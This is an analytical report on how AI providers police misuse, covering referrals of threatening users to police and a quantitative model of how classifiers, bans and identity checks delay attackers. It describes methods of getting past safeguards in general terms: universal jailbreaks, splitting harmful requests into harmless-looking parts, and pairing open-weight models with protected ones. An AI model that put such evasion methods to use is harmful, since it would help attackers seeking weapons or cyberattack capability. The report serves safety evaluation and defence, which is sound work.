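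The woman told investigators that she used AI like a diary. She reportedly denied intending to carry out an attack, according to RMF24's *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem*. The Florida law covers written threats of a mass shooting made in a way that lets another person view them. If a private chat qualifies because, unlike a paper diary, it might be read by the provider's reviewers, then the monitoring helps make the message an offence as well as providing evidence of it.

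Other reports have had varied outcomes. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* describes a user who threatened Anthropic's chief executive in August and claimed to have bought a rifle. Anthropic told the San Francisco police, who did not arrest or charge him. In another Florida case, OpenAI reported a man to the FBI for messages about killing his former girlfriend. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), the report "plausibly prevented harm". His plea is evidence that he made threats, but it doesn't show that he would have carried them out.

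A Brazilian case shows how incomplete records can affect a defendant. OpenAI told the FBI about a farmer who had allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. The FBI passed the information to Brazil, where he spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI supplied only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The replies could show whether he was making a plan, writing fiction or responding to something the model had suggested.

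The classifiers, stored conversations and reviewers in these accounts can also be used against people who jailbreak models, although none of the accounts describes a jailbreak.

### The thresholds providers state

OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Reviewers assess the flagged messages, the surrounding conversation and patterns over time, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI does not report most bans, including those for violence, to the police.

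Anthropic has published two standards for disclosing data. Its privacy policy, in force since 10 September 2026, lets the company disclose data when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or property. Its report on government requests uses a narrower test for emergencies, the danger of death or serious physical injury. Both standards cover when Anthropic may disclose data, but not when its staff will choose to. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, objects that the company made two referrals within six weeks without publishing a threshold for either.

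Neither company's published wording fits biological weapons well. The Ukrainian site ITnews reported, in a short second-hand article, that hundreds of people around the world asked ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons after model updates the previous summer. Experts reportedly considered some of the answers dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned the users but did not give their details to the police. It is unknown how many meant harm, and they could have included students, novelists and people testing the safeguards.

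Someone trying to make a pathogen may be months from being able to use it, so the risk may never look imminent in the chat. Under its newer criteria, OpenAI no longer expects a user to state a target or a date, but it still requires the risk to be imminent. The standard therefore suits a person who threatens to attack a school tomorrow better than an attacker patiently collecting technical knowledge. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers biological misuse among other harms, Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities "where appropriate". That wording leaves it more room to report slow projects, but users can't tell when it would do so.

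### Whether providers should report more

Supporters of more reporting point out that a ban protects only the provider's own service, and that the people in danger never learn of the threat. In its complaint, British Columbia also rejects privacy as an excuse, because OpenAI already had the shooter's name, email address and internet addresses, and its policy allowed it to share them to protect the public. This shows that OpenAI could have made a useful report, but it doesn't answer the privacy objection, which is about giving the information to the state.

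Altman argued in 2025 that conversations with AI should be confidential in a similar way to conversations with a doctor or lawyer. People tell chatbots about violent thoughts they will never act on, and some may stop if they expect a police visit. Those who most need to be talked out of violence could be among the first to stop. But doctors' confidentiality has exceptions for serious threats, so the comparison supports a high threshold for reporting more than it supports no reporting at all.

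Whether to report alarming accounts to the police depends largely on how many harmless ones look as alarming as the account OpenAI banned in June 2025. OpenAI has not published that number, but suppose 10,000 accounts a year reach that level and ten of their users would go on to attack someone. Reporting them all would give the police ten chances to prevent an attack, along with 9,990 reports about people who would have hurt nobody. That might be worthwhile if officers respond with a brief conversation, but it would be much harder to defend if they respond with armed raids or months in custody.

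In the United States, defendants could also try to exclude evidence that providers found under a law compelling them to search for threats. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, and courts may treat a company that searches on the government's orders as its agent. The rule on child sexual abuse material avoids this problem by requiring companies to report what they find without requiring them to look for it.

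OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the authorities between July and September 2026. Rijo notes that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison, no breakdown by country or type of threat, and no count of arrests or charges. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including those numbers. It could also publish how many referrals the police judged to be false alarms, which would show whether its threshold is too low.

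## How much harm the combined barriers prevent, and from whom

A provider may block answers, ban accounts, check identities and contact the police, but the test results for each barrier don't show how much harm they prevent together. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives the usual reason for using several safeguards, which is that if one fails, the others may still succeed. But a provider can't just multiply the failure rates from separate tests to get a combined rate, because the attackers who get past a classifier may also be the best at getting past a ban.

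Clymer and colleagues deal with much of this problem by measuring each barrier by the extra time an attacker needs to get past it. Their paper gives the fullest published method for adding up the effects of these defences. It presents a hypothetical developer's safety case, a structured argument that the risk from a system stays below a stated threshold. The attackers are novices, each with little or no experience in the subject and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

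### Two tests of the safeguards

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask. Red teamers then try to get the requested information from the protected model, in any order and with any wording. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as an unprotected model's answer). The result is a curve for each red teamer showing how many requests they had fulfilled after a given number of hours.

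Real bans would disrupt this test, because a banned red teamer stops looking for jailbreaks. In the main evaluation, the developer therefore leaves the accounts open, tells red teamers when it would have banned them, and adds time to their scores. The red teamers still have a reason to avoid bans, because their pay depends on getting more answers in less time.

A separate ban evaluation determines how much time to add for each ban. A second red team tries to get past the identity checks and back into the service. If getting back in takes two days, a red teamer who would have been banned five times has ten days added to their time. The developer needs to repeat this evaluation only when it changes its identity checks.

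Several details make the main evaluation more likely to overstate the danger than understate it. Red teamers can start with the easiest requests, while a real attacker must follow the project's order. Red teamers can also search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, as an attacker would. The developer pays them for success and avoids hiring anyone who owns shares in the company. It also continues the tests after release, because many more people will then be looking for weaknesses.

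### From delay to harm

The central equation shifts the attacker's chance of success to a later date:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The symbols have these meanings:

- r is the number of harmful requests the attacker has fulfilled.
- Q is the number of such requests an attacker makes per day with an unprotected model, so r/Q is the number of days the project has taken.
- E(r) is the extra time the attacker spends evading safeguards to fulfil r requests, including time lost to bans. It varies between attackers.
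- p_pre(t) is the chance of success for someone who invests t days with the unprotected model.
- p_post(t) is the same chance with the protected model.

An attacker facing the safeguards therefore reaches the same chance of success as before, but E(r) days later. Some attackers will have given up by then. To estimate yearly harm, the developer calculates

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the expected number of attempts per year, D is the expected damage from each success, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to work. The model's uplift is R with the protected model minus R with no AI model at all.

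Suppose a project needs 60 answers and an attacker can use three a day, so the project takes 20 days with an unprotected model. Suppose also that attackers' patience is exponentially distributed with a mean of 30 days, so the share still working after t days is e^(−t/30). For simplicity, assume that anyone who keeps going long enough finishes the project.

| Situation | Days needed | Attackers who finish |
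|---|---|---|
| Unprotected model | 20 | 51% |
| Safeguards add 30 days | 50 | 19% |
| Bans add another 10 days | 60 | 14% |
| No AI model | 90 | 5% |

The unprotected model raises the share of attackers who finish by 46 percentage points compared with having no model. With all the barriers in place, the increase is about 9 points, so the barriers remove roughly four-fifths of the uplift. If the barriers delayed attackers by 70 days or more, using the model would save them no time.

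The paper's equation for the harm with no AI model appears to contain a mistake. It uses the success curve for the unprotected model, although Clymer and colleagues define a separate curve for having no model. As printed, the equation would give an uplift of −38 points in this example, which would mean that releasing the model prevented harm.

An average delay can also be misleading. If half the attackers evaded the safeguards immediately and the other half needed 60 days, the average would be 30 days. Ignoring bans, 29% of attackers would finish in that case, compared with 19% if everyone needed 30 days. The developer therefore needs the whole distribution of E(r), which is why the method starts with a separate curve for each red teamer.

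### What recent tests measure

Published tests are consistent with a wide range of delays. The one serious failure of Anthropic's production classifier took nearly four eight-hour days to find, but the red teamers worked for the equivalent of 217 such days in total. In the worked example without bans, 45% of attackers would finish if the delay were four days, and almost none would if it were 217. Novices would probably need longer than the experienced red teamers, unless someone gave them a jailbreak.

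FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak in the strongest models at $14,000 or more. The novices in the safety case have less than $30,000, so some could afford to try, but they may not find a jailbreak however much they spend.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each try were refused independently at those rates, an attacker would need about 12 tries on average to get an answer from Astra and between two and three with Sol. Without bans, 12 tries might take only a few minutes. If the provider closed the account after three refusals, the attacker's chance of getting an answer before the ban would be 23% with Astra and 79% with Sol.

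OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. This can slow suspicious users without banning them but, like a ban, it has no effect on an account that OpenAI hasn't linked to the flagged one.

Developers are hard to compare because a jailbreak may unlock anything from one minor behaviour to a wide range of dangerous help. In 2026, Anthropic noted that the industry had no agreed way to describe this severity, and published a proposal. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, has since released a first common framework for jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. To apply the method of Clymer and colleagues, a developer would also need to measure how much time an attacker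 loses to its bans, which these refusal rates and search costs don't show.

### The assumptions behind the estimate

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions. They acknowledge that some are false, but say a developer can choose its numbers so that the errors overstate the risk.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Causing large-scale harm takes at least two weeks | Some cyberattacks may take hours |
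| The yearly number of attempts is fixed, and they are spread evenly | A new jailbreak or a widely reported attack may prompt many attempts at once |
| Attempts are independent | Attackers can share a jailbreak |
| The model affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes | Fear of arrest may deter attackers, or the model may help them cause more damage |
| Safeguards don't change the requests or their order | Attackers may ask for smaller pieces that look harmless |
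| Attackers want a fixed number of answers a day | Someone with a temporary jailbreak may collect everything at once |

The calculation overstates the harm if attackers fear a police visit, because it counts only the time they lose. Most of the other errors would make it understate the harm.

An attacker can avoid much of the expected delay by dividing harmful requests into harmless-looking parts. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-5 answered only about 1% of their biology questions when asked directly, but 48.3% of the harmless-looking parts. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 3% and 42%. The main evaluation can capture this effect if the red teamers in the safety case also divide their requests and do it well. Harmless-looking questions would also trigger fewer flags, so bans would add less delay.

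Clymer and colleagues assume that a novice can't benefit from more than three answers a day, because the rest of the day goes into other work. During the test, the developer therefore updates its defences every 24 hours or after three fulfilled requests, whichever comes first. The assumption is reasonable when each question depends on the result of that day's laboratory work, but less so when an attacker can plan ahead, collect 60 answers in an afternoon and continue offline. A patch or ban the next morning would then have no effect on the rest of the project.

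Experts also have to estimate how many people will try, how patient they are and how much damage a success would cause. If average patience in the worked example were 60 days instead of 30, the share who finished despite all the barriers would rise from 14% to 37%. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and warn that exaggerating every risk could burden companies unnecessarily. The method is most useful for comparing defences under the same assumptions, and a developer would need much better evidence before treating its output as a forecast of casualties.

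### Whether a month is fast enough

In the safety case, the developer has one month to respond once it sees that the risk will exceed the threshold. It can strengthen the safeguards or, if that fails, restrict access to the model. Clymer and colleagues chose the one-month limit arbitrarily and tested it in a simulation where a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. With their example numbers, the risk took three months to exceed the threshold.

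That simulation assumes the jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt an attack or when they start. A publicly shared jailbreak could change both. In the worked example, an attacker with a universal jailbreak needs only 20 days, so some attackers would finish before the month ended. The total risk might still stay below the threshold if few attempts were under way.

Providers can sometimes act within a month. The 2026 campaign to extract reasoning from OpenAI's models ran for about four weeks before OpenAI stopped it, and Anthropic had an improved classifier for Fable 5 within 18 days of the US order. But the month in the safety case starts when the developer notices the problem. If an attacker keeps a jailbreak private and triggers few flags, the developer may not know it needs to respond.

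Cyberattacks can also happen much faster. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a test on a hardened simulated company network, which AISI reported in December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra gained administrative control of the target systems in every completed run, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded every time, but took a median of 42.6 hours and cost $429.

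AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the network had no security team to respond. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The test therefore doesn't show that a jailbroken public model could break into a well-defended company, but it does show how little time might remain once an attacker got past the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast harms as an open problem. The provider has to block the request or stop the model while it is working, because a later patch would protect only other targets.

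### Which attackers the barriers stop

Companies' safety policies often describe attackers vaguely. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) compared the policies of 12 developers. Magic, which develops AI for programming, specified an attacker with three months, $1 million of computing and the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate. Others used terms such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them, and at least three described no attacker. Zhang proposes that developers specify an attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

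Time is the easiest of these to add to the worked example. The table uses the same 20-day project for five kinds of attacker. The patience and delay figures are illustrative guesses, and the last column is based on the evidence in earlier sections.

| Attacker | Average patience | Delay from barriers | Share who finish: without barriers, then with them | Most useful defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
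| Curious user | 1 day | 40 days | Almost none, almost none | A refusal or warning |
| Lone novice | 30 days | 40 days | 51%, 14% | Strong classifiers, bans and identity checks |
| Skilled jailbreaker | 30 days | 5 days | 51%, 43% | Account monitoring and bounties |
| Organised group | 180 days | 20 days | 89%, 80% | Linking accounts and verifying customers |
| State-backed team | 1,000 days | 20 days | 98%, 96% | Restricting access to the most capable models |

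Curious users usually want to see whether the model will answer, so they are unlikely to finish a long harmful project even without barriers. They can still contribute to serious harm by publishing a jailbreak that a more dangerous person uses.

The barriers prevent more harm from lone novices than from anyone else, because novices have limited time and may be unable to find a jailbreak themselves. Novices may also gain a great deal from an unprotected model. Zhang describes a trial published in March 2026 in which novices who could use several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices with only internet search. The trial tested knowledge, so it doesn't show how much the models would improve a novice's chances of success in a laboratory.

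Classifiers delay skilled jailbreakers much less than novices, and skilled jailbreakers may also know how to avoid having their accounts flagged. Some are held back by not knowing the subject, as Scale AI's red teamers were on dangerous biology. Jailbreakers who sell or share their methods may be the greater danger. Clymer and colleagues suggest paying people who report jailbreaks, and buying jailbreaks on black markets when they sell for less than a novice might spend.

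An organised group can hire a skilled jailbreaker, buy more accounts and continue for months, so a few weeks' delay has little effect. But its size can make it easier to detect, as in the 2026 extraction campaign. A small, disciplined group would leave less evidence.

State-backed teams can employ specialists, obtain convincing identities and run their own models. They may gain little from a commercial model in subjects they already know well, but Zhang reports that Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. A provider is more likely to limit their gain if it restricts its strongest models to verified customers and protects the weights from theft.

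### Harm that needs few answers, and shared jailbreaks

An attacker who needs only three answers can get them from an unprotected model in one day. How much the safeguards help depends on whether they slow every request or mainly make the first jailbreak hard to find. The table leaves out bans and assumes that attackers are willing to keep trying for an average of 30 days.

| Time spent evading safeguards | Attackers who finish a 3-answer project | Attackers who finish a 60-answer project |
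|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 51% |
| Half a day per answer | 92% | 19% |
| 30 days to find a universal jailbreak, then none | 36% | 19% |

The two kinds of delay work equally well against the longer project, but only the delay before the first answer does much against the shorter one. Bans tend to hinder attackers over a series of attempts, so they are less useful when a few answers are enough to cause harm. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their kind of safety case is hard to justify for such harms.

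The delay before the first answer disappears once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, because nobody else has to spend 30 days finding one. Until the provider patches the jailbreak, the shares of people who finish return to 97% and 51%. Bans may still slow people who use it, if the provider can recognise the harmful answers afterwards.

Blocking the exact wording of published jailbreaks isn't enough. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's results, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) expected widely shared prompts to fail because providers patch them. They adapted the underlying ideas and still found many universal jailbreaks for two of the leading models.

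### Attackers who can use another provider

An attacker who can choose among several equally capable models will use the one that takes the least time. If one provider's safeguards add 30 days and a competitor's add two, the attacker is delayed by two days. In the worked example without bans, 48% of attackers would then finish, although the first provider's own safety case might show only 19%.

Public tests suggest large differences between providers. Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks on each of the leading models. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one subject.

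| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks from 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

These attacks did not adapt to the model's replies, so the zeros don't show how well the two strongest models would resist a persistent person. The counts for the two weaker models are more likely too low than too high. In a check of 600 attempts, the automated graders missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes.

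Other testers also found wide differences between models. The technology company Cisco reports success rates for multi-turn attacks from 7.89% to 88.30% across 15 closed models. When Davies compared the latest models from different providers, AISI needed about 30 minutes to jailbreak some and about five hours for others.

Attackers who switch to a less protected model may get worse answers, and each service they try has a chance to detect them. FAR.AI describes the search as a race to find a weak model before giving up or attracting the attention of security staff. But each provider normally sees only its own part of the search, so providers don't learn of each other's bans unless they share information.

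The uplift from one model also depends on which other models attackers can use. Suppose two equally capable models both have weak safeguards. Each company could argue that its model adds almost no risk, because attackers could use the other one. Both could be right, but strengthening both models would still reduce the share of attackers who finish from 48% to 19%. This is a good reason for a common minimum standard. Timm and colleagues propose one that requires models to withstand known or easily found jailbreaks for cyberattacks and mass-casualty weapons, and say developers can meet it with defences that competitors already use.

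### Attackers who can use open-weight models

An attacker can also avoid a provider's barriers by using an open-weight model. Suppose the best such model would let an attacker finish the example project in 40 days. About 26% of attackers would then finish, even if a commercial provider's barriers made its own model take 60 days. The barriers would still prevent some harm, because 51% would finish with an unprotected commercial model. But once the barriers had added 20 days, any further delay would only make attackers switch to the open-weight model.

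These barriers can prevent less harm as open-weight models improve, because attackers can use those models instead. Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the leading closed models by six months to a year. On one test of practical biological knowledge and troubleshooting in August 2025, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model. The gap may be wider in other subjects, and a test score doesn't show how much either model would help a real attacker.

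Attackers can also combine open-weight and protected models. Brown and colleagues used a small open-weight model to split up dangerous questions and assemble the answers from a stronger, protected model. The small model could not answer the questions reliably by itself. Monitoring the protected model is therefore still worthwhile as long as it can supply knowledge that open-weight models lack.

When a model has a new and dangerous capability, the provider's barriers may mainly delay misuse until an open-weight model can match that capability. Clymer and colleagues note that measures outside the model, such as using AI to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure, can also make attacks less likely to succeed or less damaging if they do. Six months of restricted access could prevent lasting harm if defenders used the time for such repairs. Otherwise, the restrictions might only postpone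 much of the harm.
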